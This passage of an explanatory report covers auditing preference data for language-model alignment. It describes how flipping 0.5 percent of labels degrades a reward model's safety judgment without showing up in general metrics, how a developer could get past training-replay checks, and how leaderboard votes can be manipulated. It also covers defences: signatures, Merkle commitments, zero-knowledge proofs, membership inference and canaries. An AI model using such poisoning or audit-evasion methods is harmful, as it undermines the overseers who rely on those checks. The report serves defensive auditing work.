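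Models may eventually imitate human annotators so well that labels alone can't show whether a person produced them. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes work on a test of whether people could mistake a model's annotations for human ones, in their reasoning and subjectivity as well as their accuracy. For now, records of how long each annotator took and how they worked can usefully supplement statistical tests.

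### Tampering with a small share of labels

*SAFER*, which examines the internal workings of reward models, shows that changing a few labels can make a model worse at judging safety without noticeably affecting its general quality. *SAFER* trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety pairs, with labels changed on 0.5 percent of the pairs, selected for their influence on safety. Accuracy on safety tests fell by 9 points for the smaller model and 8 for the larger, while accuracy on ordinary chat did not noticeably decline. Changing the same number of labels at random had no clear effect.

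An overall error rate is therefore weak evidence about deliberate tampering, and a general benchmark may not reveal it. Public votes are also vulnerable. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulating fewer than 2 percent of votes could raise many chatbots two or three places in a ranking.

#### Why random samples miss it

If 0.5 percent of the pairs in a training set of 47,000 have been tampered with, that is 235 pairs. A random sample of 300 has a 78 percent chance of including at least one of them. But if a quarter of the labels are wrong anyway, the same sample contains about 75 ordinary errors, and one or two tampered pairs don't stand out among them. A reviewer who recognizes only one tampered pair in ten has a 14 percent chance of finding any in the sample.

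Using a larger sample would be impractical. Tampering on this scale raises the overall error rate by at most half a percentage point, and measuring a 25 percent error rate to within half a percentage point would take almost 29,000 pairs.

#### What detection can achieve

Methods for finding mislabelled pairs narrow the search for tampered ones but produce many false alarms. The filter in *Two Minds Better Than One* caught 83 percent of randomly flipped labels and wrongly flagged about 11 percent of correct ones. If it worked as well on deliberate changes, it would flag 195 of the 235 tampered pairs along with more than 5,100 others. A reviewer would find one tampered pair for every 27 flagged, compared with one in 200 in a random sample. Deliberate changes are probably harder to find than random ones, so real performance may be worse.

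SAFER focuses on safety. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the reward model's internal activity and looked for the features that differed most between chosen and rejected responses. GPT-4o rated how closely these features relate to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. GPT-4o and human raters gave identical ratings to more than 80 percent of 500 other features. SAFER then gives each pair a score, which is low when the chosen response looks less safe than the rejected one.

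An auditor can sensibly start by reading the low-scoring pairs. Removing the lowest-scoring 4 percent raised accuracy on safety tests from 92.3 to 94.2 percent for the smaller reward model and from 94.9 to 96.5 percent for the larger one. Removing 4 percent at random changed accuracy by less than a point. Removing the lowest-scoring 10 percent helped less than removing the lowest 4 percent, which the researchers attribute to the loss of rare but informative cases.

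These gains are small, and the researchers did not optimize a policy against the improved reward models or measure how many tampered labels the scores would find. A reward model trained on tampered labels may have learned to treat some unsafe responses as safe, and its scores could then miss the pairs that caused this. A reward model trained on other data is therefore a better choice for calculating the scores.

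Tampering is easier to find when it has a single source. Suppose 140 annotators labelled about 336 pairs each, and one of them made all 235 changes. If the auditor relabels 20 pairs from every annotator, 2,800 in total, a typical annotator will have about 5 wrong labels and the tamperer about 15. The auditor can also leave out one vendor's or one week's labels at a time, train a small reward model on the rest, and test it on safety pairs written for the purpose. In SAFER's experiments, removing data at random changed safety accuracy by about a point at most, so it would be a clear warning if leaving out one batch raised accuracy by 8 or 9 points.

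None of these checks works well if someone edited labels from many annotators after they were submitted. The auditor then has to compare the training set with the vendor's original files, or with records that the annotators signed when they made each choice.

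## Tracing provenance and linking a dataset to a trained model

Suppose someone at the developer reversed 235 of the 47,000 labels after the annotators submitted them. To prove it, an auditor needs to know whether the annotators made the choices in the vendor's files, whether anyone changed the dataset after that, and whether the developer trained the model on this dataset or on another one. Signed records help with the first question and published hashes with the second. The third is much harder to answer, because a model's weights contain no list of the data used to train them.

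### Signed annotation records

An annotator uses a private key to create a digital signature for a particular record, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone then changes even one character of the record, the check fails.

The signature has to cover everything that gives the label its meaning: the prompt, both responses in the order the annotator saw them, the choice, the time and the version of the instructions. If it covers only the pair's ID number and the answer "first response", someone can swap the two responses and the signature will still be valid. When a second annotator corrects a label, the correction should be a new signed record beside the old one, so the auditor can see both.

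A developer that stores its annotators' private keys can sign any label in their names. It is safer for the annotation software to create each key on the annotator's own device, and for the vendor to send the public keys to the auditor before work starts. A dishonest vendor could still invent annotators, so it makes sense to compare the number of keys with the payment records.

### Reconstructing provenance from documents

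For a dataset without signatures, the auditor has to work from papers, code repositories and licences. A good model is the licence audit mentioned earlier, by Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. It covered 1,858 datasets in 44 collections, including HH and SHP. Developers often repackage such datasets several times, so the team traced each one from its original sources, through the curated dataset, to the collection that people download. For licences, they followed a fixed procedure:

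1. Gather every licence statement from the paper, the code repository and the hosting sites.
2. Look for a licence that the creators gave to the data itself, since a repository's licence may cover only the code.
3. Record whether the licence permits commercial use, requires attribution, and requires derived data to carry the same terms.
4. If several licences apply, use the strictest condition of each kind.

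The team also recorded who created each dataset, where its text came from and whether it contained output from OpenAI's models. When a hosting site listed the wrong licence, that licence was often more permissive than the one the creators had chosen. By searching more thoroughly, the team cut the share of datasets with no stated licence from over 72 percent to 30 percent.

An auditor of preference data can follow the same chain but needs more detail. Mahari and colleagues describe whole datasets rather than individual pairs, and record when the creators published the data rather than when annotators labelled it. An auditor can use their method to find out that a collection contains pairs with a non-commercial licence, but not to establish who made a particular label or under which instructions.

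### Detecting later changes with hashes

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same one. If the vendor sends the auditor a hash of the dataset on the day of delivery, the vendor commits to that exact version without revealing its contents. The auditor can later hash the developer's copy and check whether the two hashes match.

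A label usually has only two possible values, so an outsider who knows the rest of a record could hash both versions and see which one matches. To prevent this, the vendor adds a long random number to each record before hashing it.

A single hash shows that something changed, but not where. A Merkle tree solves this by combining the record hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, is left. In this example, someone reverses the label of the third of four preference pairs. To keep the arithmetic short, the example replaces SHA-256 with a toy rule: multiply the left hash by 3 and the right hash by 5, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97.

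| Hash of | Original dataset | Altered dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Pair 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Pair 3 | 78 | 51 |
| Pair 4 | 33 | 33 |
| Pairs 1 and 2 | 39 | 39 |
| Pairs 3 and 4 | 11 | 27 |
| Root | 75 | 58 |

The original root is 75, the remainder when 3 × 39 + 5 × 11 = 172 is divided by 97. The altered root is 58, so the auditor knows the datasets differ. One level down, the left branch is still 39 but the right branch has changed from 11 to 27, so the change must be in pair 3 or pair 4. Comparing those two hashes identifies pair 3. A forger could easily defeat the toy rule, which has only 97 possible results, but not SHA-256.

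The tree also lets a developer prove that one pair belongs to the original dataset without revealing the others. For pair 3, the developer hands over the pair and the hashes 33 and 39. The auditor hashes the pair to get 78, combines it with 33 to get 11, then combines 39 with 11 to get 75, the published root. For 47,000 pairs, a proof needs at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. An auditor can therefore check a random sample against the root without a copy of the dataset.

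Commitments are most useful when made at every stage of curation. With one root for the 60,000 delivered pairs and another for the 47,000 training pairs, the auditor can check that each training pair appears unaltered in the delivery. The 235 reversed labels would fail this check, as would legitimate corrections unless they came with their own signed records. The 13,000 delivered pairs missing from the training set are the ones the developer removed.

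### What signatures and commitments can't show

Neither a signature nor a commitment shows that a label is honest, because an annotator who clicks at random or pastes both responses into a chatbot can still sign the result.

A commitment also can't show that the dataset was complete when someone hashed it. A vendor could collect 61,000 pairs, delete 1,000 embarrassing ones and commit to the other 60,000, and every later check would succeed. This is harder to do if the annotation software numbers each annotator's signed records in sequence, so that a deleted record leaves a gap, and if the vendor sends a new root to an outside party every day, which leaves little time to delete anything. If the developer first produces a root when the audit begins, it shows only that the data haven't changed since then.

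### Replaying the training run

The most direct way to connect the dataset to the model is to repeat the training and see whether the same model comes out. Rerunning everything is usually too expensive. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a cheaper approach, in which the developer saves the model's weights at regular checkpoints and the auditor reruns only selected segments between them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, add several tests to this idea:

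1. Before training, the developer hashes every example and uses the combined hashes, with a random number of its own, to produce a seed. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data.
2. After training, the developer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
3. The auditor recalculates the seed and checks that it gives the reported initial weights and data order.
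4. For a 1 percent sample of each segment, the auditor checks whether the model's loss fell, relative to its loss on unseen data, right after it trained on that segment. Models briefly memorize what they have just seen, so an invented checkpoint lacks this trace.
5. The auditor looks for unusual jumps in the weights between checkpoints, retrains the suspicious segments, and compares the results with the reported weights. They should match closely but not exactly, because hardware adds small random differences.

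The seed prevents a developer who trained on altered data from presenting a clean version afterwards, because reversing even one label changes the dataset's hash, which changes the seed and the entire data order. But a developer who plans the deception can calculate the seed from the clean data, then train on reversed labels in the same order. The later tests would have to catch this, and Choi and colleagues accept that the tests will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in only a few examples.

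The tests in steps 1 to 4 use about 1.3 percent of the computation of the original training run, not counting retraining. The largest full demonstration used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, although the memorization effect also appeared in published checkpoints of a model with 1 billion. In one simulated fraud, the researchers secretly added data to one of 18 training segments. The memorization test could not detect the addition, because an auditor can't test for undisclosed data. Retraining the segment did reveal it, even when the addition was only 5 percent and came from a different source. But an auditor who retrained three segments at random would have only a one in six chance of including the altered one. A jump in the weights can point to the right segment, but a modest addition spread over a few segments would escape detection.

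The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the policy generates its training responses during training, so the developer can't specify the data in advance. It should work for training a reward model or for DPO, which both use a fixed set of pairs, although Choi and colleagues tested neither. These runs start from an existing language model, so the seed would control the data order but not most of the initial weights. One pass over 47,000 pairs is short enough that an auditor could often rerun all of it. After rerunning a reward model's training, the auditor would still need logs showing that the developer used this reward model, and not another one, to score the policy's responses.

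Replay also requires the auditor to have suitable hardware and to see the developer's data, weights and code. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) still listed exposure of confidential material and the need to duplicate the training compute as the drawbacks of replay.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data used in it. To prove a training run, the developer commits to the dataset and the starting weights, then expresses every step of training as a set of equations. The proof shows that the committed data satisfy these equations and lead to the committed final weights. In the design from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails, except with negligible probability, if the developer replaces an example with one from outside the permitted data, skips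 an update or changes a setting.

The difficulty is the amount of computation these systems need. Liang and colleagues compared their own system, zkLLMPoT, with four earlier ones: zkPoT, ZKAudit, Kaizen and Confidential-DPproof. The table adds the system from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which works with LoRA, an efficient kind of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to a frozen model. For the last two systems, the table shows the largest model.

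| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to commit | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training of a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 62 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Confidential-DPproof | Privacy-protected training of a simple statistical model | 41,000 | Included | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | One training step of an image classifier | 3.5 million | Included | 5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step of an image classifier | 10.1 million | 4 minutes | 15 minutes |
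| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning step on a single example | 13 billion | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score, not its training | 13 billion | About 30 minutes, once per model | 2 minutes |

With zkLoRA, the auditor can check each proof in under 4 seconds, but the developer's work takes 13.4 minutes per example on a single graphics processor. At that rate, one pass over 47,000 examples would take about 437 days, and preference pairs could take twice as long because each contains two responses. More processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work. Liao and colleagues also used ordinary web text, so someone would have to extend the system to preference training.

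zkLLMPoT avoids this cost by proving nothing about the training. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on refusals, and the developer commits to the weights. Only then does the auditor reveal the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The proof shows what the committed model scored. The published times are sums of measurements of separate operations on artificial inputs, not timings of a complete proof for a real model.

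The certificate is useful for confirming a claim about a model's behaviour, but many different datasets could lead to the same score. Liang and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of provenance. It could support a test for traces of particular preference pairs, because the developer could prove the model's loss on them without handing over the weights.

Even a complete proof of training covers only the run between two sets of weights. The starting model may already have learned from undisclosed pairs, and the developer could train the final model further before release. The auditor therefore has to check where the starting weights came from and whether the released model matches the committed one.

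### Attested secure hardware

Secure hardware replaces a mathematical proof with trust in a processor. It runs the training program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the program when it loads, and the program hashes the dataset it reads and the weights it produces. The processor then uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a report containing all three hashes. An auditor who has read the program and knows the dataset's hash can check that the weights came from that dataset without seeing the preference pairs.

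This should require far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the processor only has to train the model without proving every operation. It could also cover reinforcement learning, since the program can record responses as the policy generates them.

In return, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and anyone who extracts a signing key can forge reports. The program also has to be correct, because if it hashes one file and trains on another, a false report will carry a valid signature. Large training runs use many processors, and all of those that handle the data or weights need this protection, so a developer that offers such reports should demonstrate them on a run as large as the one under audit. For replay, Choi and colleagues suggest an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust, which would also keep the data and weights from leaving.

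### Membership inference on preference pairs

Replay, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware all need the developer's cooperation. Membership inference instead involves looking for traces of particular examples in the finished model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) defines the task for preference data as finding out whether a developer used a given prompt, preferred response and rejected response to train the reward model or the policy.

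DPO leaves a fairly direct trace because it makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) scores each pair using the average log-probability of the response tokens, in the trained model and in the same model before DPO. In a simple version of this score, suppose training raises the average for the preferred response by 0.15 and lowers it for the rejected one by 0.25, so the gap between them grows by 0.40. If the gap grows by only 0.25 on similar pairs that the model never saw, the first pair is more likely to have been in the training data.

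The auditor needs log-probabilities from both models and a comparison group whose pairs match the dataset in subject and style. Otherwise, a high score may mean only that the model has learned a general preference. A vendor can provide this group by holding back 1,000 random pairs before delivery. Public datasets such as HH pose a further problem because the base model may have seen their text before preference training.

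Experiments in this area are still small. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* used a 2-billion-parameter model and 100 DPO steps for its larger test. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tried to distinguish 1,000 training pairs from 1,000 unseen ones in models trained on OpenAssistant conversations. The test still worked to some extent when the model was trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of each example. It did little better than guessing when the model was trained on synthetic pairs generated from the real ones. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out that a developer used the dataset to generate synthetic training data.

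A related test in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) guesses which response the dataset preferred by comparing how strongly the trained model and a model not trained on the labels separate the two responses. An auditor could apply this test to the 235 reversed labels. Suppose comparable models favor the reversed label half the time, but the audited model favors it in 141 of the 235 pairs, or 60 percent. Each guess is weak evidence, but the probability of getting at least 141 by chance is about 0.1 percent.

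With PPO, only the reward model trains on the pairs, so it is the better place to look if the developer grants access.

### Behavioral canaries

An auditor who can plant data in advance has another option. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, wanted to find out whether a provider uses customers' documents for reinforcement learning after promising not to. Their method works as follows:

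1. The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker and asks questions about them.
2. The questions instruct the model to insert an unusual string of capital letters into its answer when the marker is present, and the auditor gives better feedback to answers that do so.
3. Later, the auditor shows the released model new documents, with and without the marker, and without the instruction.
4. If the marker makes the string more likely, the provider has probably trained on the documents.

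The researchers simulated this with language models of about 2 billion parameters. For each of two tasks, they trained 50 policies with the documents and 50 without them, and made 1 percent of the examples canaries. On question answering, the test detected 67 percent of the violating policies (interval 33 to 77 percent) and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the compliant ones. The AUROC was 0.756, meaning that a random violating policy scores higher than a random compliant one about 76 percent of the time. On meeting summaries, the test detected 60 percent, with an AUROC of 0.762.

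The traces are faint, so the auditor has to combine many comparisons. On question answering, the marker made the string only about 8 percent more likely on average. The signal weakened when canaries made up 0.5 percent of the data and nearly disappeared at 0.1 percent. Testing for a more traditional canary, a random string that the model might memorize, did no better than guessing.

The marker had a far more visible effect on the reward models, raising their scores by an average of 0.48 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that about 17 percent of the signal survived in the policy, but this is not a real survival rate because it divides a figure in log-probability by one in reward points.

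#### What a positive result means

Suppose one provider in ten misuses data, and an auditor tests 1,000 of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 providers that misuse data | 67 | 33 |
| 900 providers that comply | 90 | 810 |

Of the 157 flagged providers, only 67, or 43 percent, are violators. That share falls to 27 percent if the true detection rate is 33 percent, the bottom of its interval. In the experiment, where half of the policies were violators, the share was 87 percent. A positive result is therefore a good reason to ask a provider for training logs, but not enough to accuse it.

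Running the test again on the same model may not help much, because some of the violating policies gave a strong signal and others gave none. A stricter threshold looks more promising. In the experiment, the detection rate hardly changed when the researchers reduced the false positive rate from 10 to 1 percent. If that held in practice, 67 of 76 flagged providers, or 88 percent, would be violators. But the experiment had only 50 compliant policies, so even if the test flagged none of them, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 6 percent.

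A real auditor also has only one released model and can't train 50 compliant versions to set the threshold. A possible substitute is to test many markers the auditor never submitted and see how much their scores vary. The method also requires log-probabilities, which not every provider offers, and it fails if the provider's filtering removes the canaries.

A vendor could adapt the idea to detect use of its preference dataset. In a dataset of 47,000 pairs, 1 percent would be 470 canaries. Adding them would be deliberate tampering, so the vendor would have to tell the auditor about them and choose a harmless trait. A positive result would suggest that the developer used the vendor's data, but the developer could have used other data too.

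### Influence functions as evidence

Once an auditor knows which dataset the developer used, the next question is often which pairs caused a particular behaviour. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example would change if a training example had slightly more weight:

influence of z on z′ = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients ∇L(z) and ∇L(z′) measure how the losses on the training and test examples change with the model's parameters, and H is the curvature of the average training loss. Suppose a model has one parameter, the gradients are 2 and 3, and the curvature is 4. The influence is −3 × 2 / 4 = −1.5, so giving the training pair more weight would lower the test loss. Removing the pair from a dataset of 100,000 would raise the test loss by about 1.5 / 100,000.

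Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, adapted this to each stage of training from human feedback:

| Stage | Model they examined | Loss they used |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses | Language model | Prediction of the next token |
| PPO | Reward model | Bradley–Terry loss on pairs |
| DPO | Policy | DPO loss on pairs |

Researchers trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 preference pairs from the HH dataset. Agreement with stereotyped statements rose from below 40 percent to over 80 percent, mostly during the supervised stage. Leakage of private information also increased, but mainly during PPO or DPO. A developer who examined only the finished model might therefore look for the cause in the wrong stage. The researchers then picked pairs that looked harmful to a human reader and found that the pairs' influence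 scores mostly agreed with that judgment.

That agreement is encouraging but limited, because the researchers did not remove the most influential pairs and retrain to see whether the behaviour changed. The scores also depend on several approximations. Calculating the exact curvature of a large model takes too much compute, and the shortcut they used suits LoRA better than the full fine-tuning they had done, so they had to convert the models afterwards. They justify the method partly by saying that the losses are convex, but a loss that is convex in a model's output scores generally isn't convex in the parameters of a neural network. For PPO, the influence scores describe the reward model and don't measure what happened when the policy exploited it.

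Influence scores are even weaker evidence of provenance. The formula gives a number for any pair, including one the model never trained on, so a high score can't prove that a pair was in the dataset. An auditor can reasonably use the scores to decide which pairs to read first. To show that those pairs caused a behaviour, the developer has to retrain without them and compare the result with a run that leaves out the same number of random pairs.
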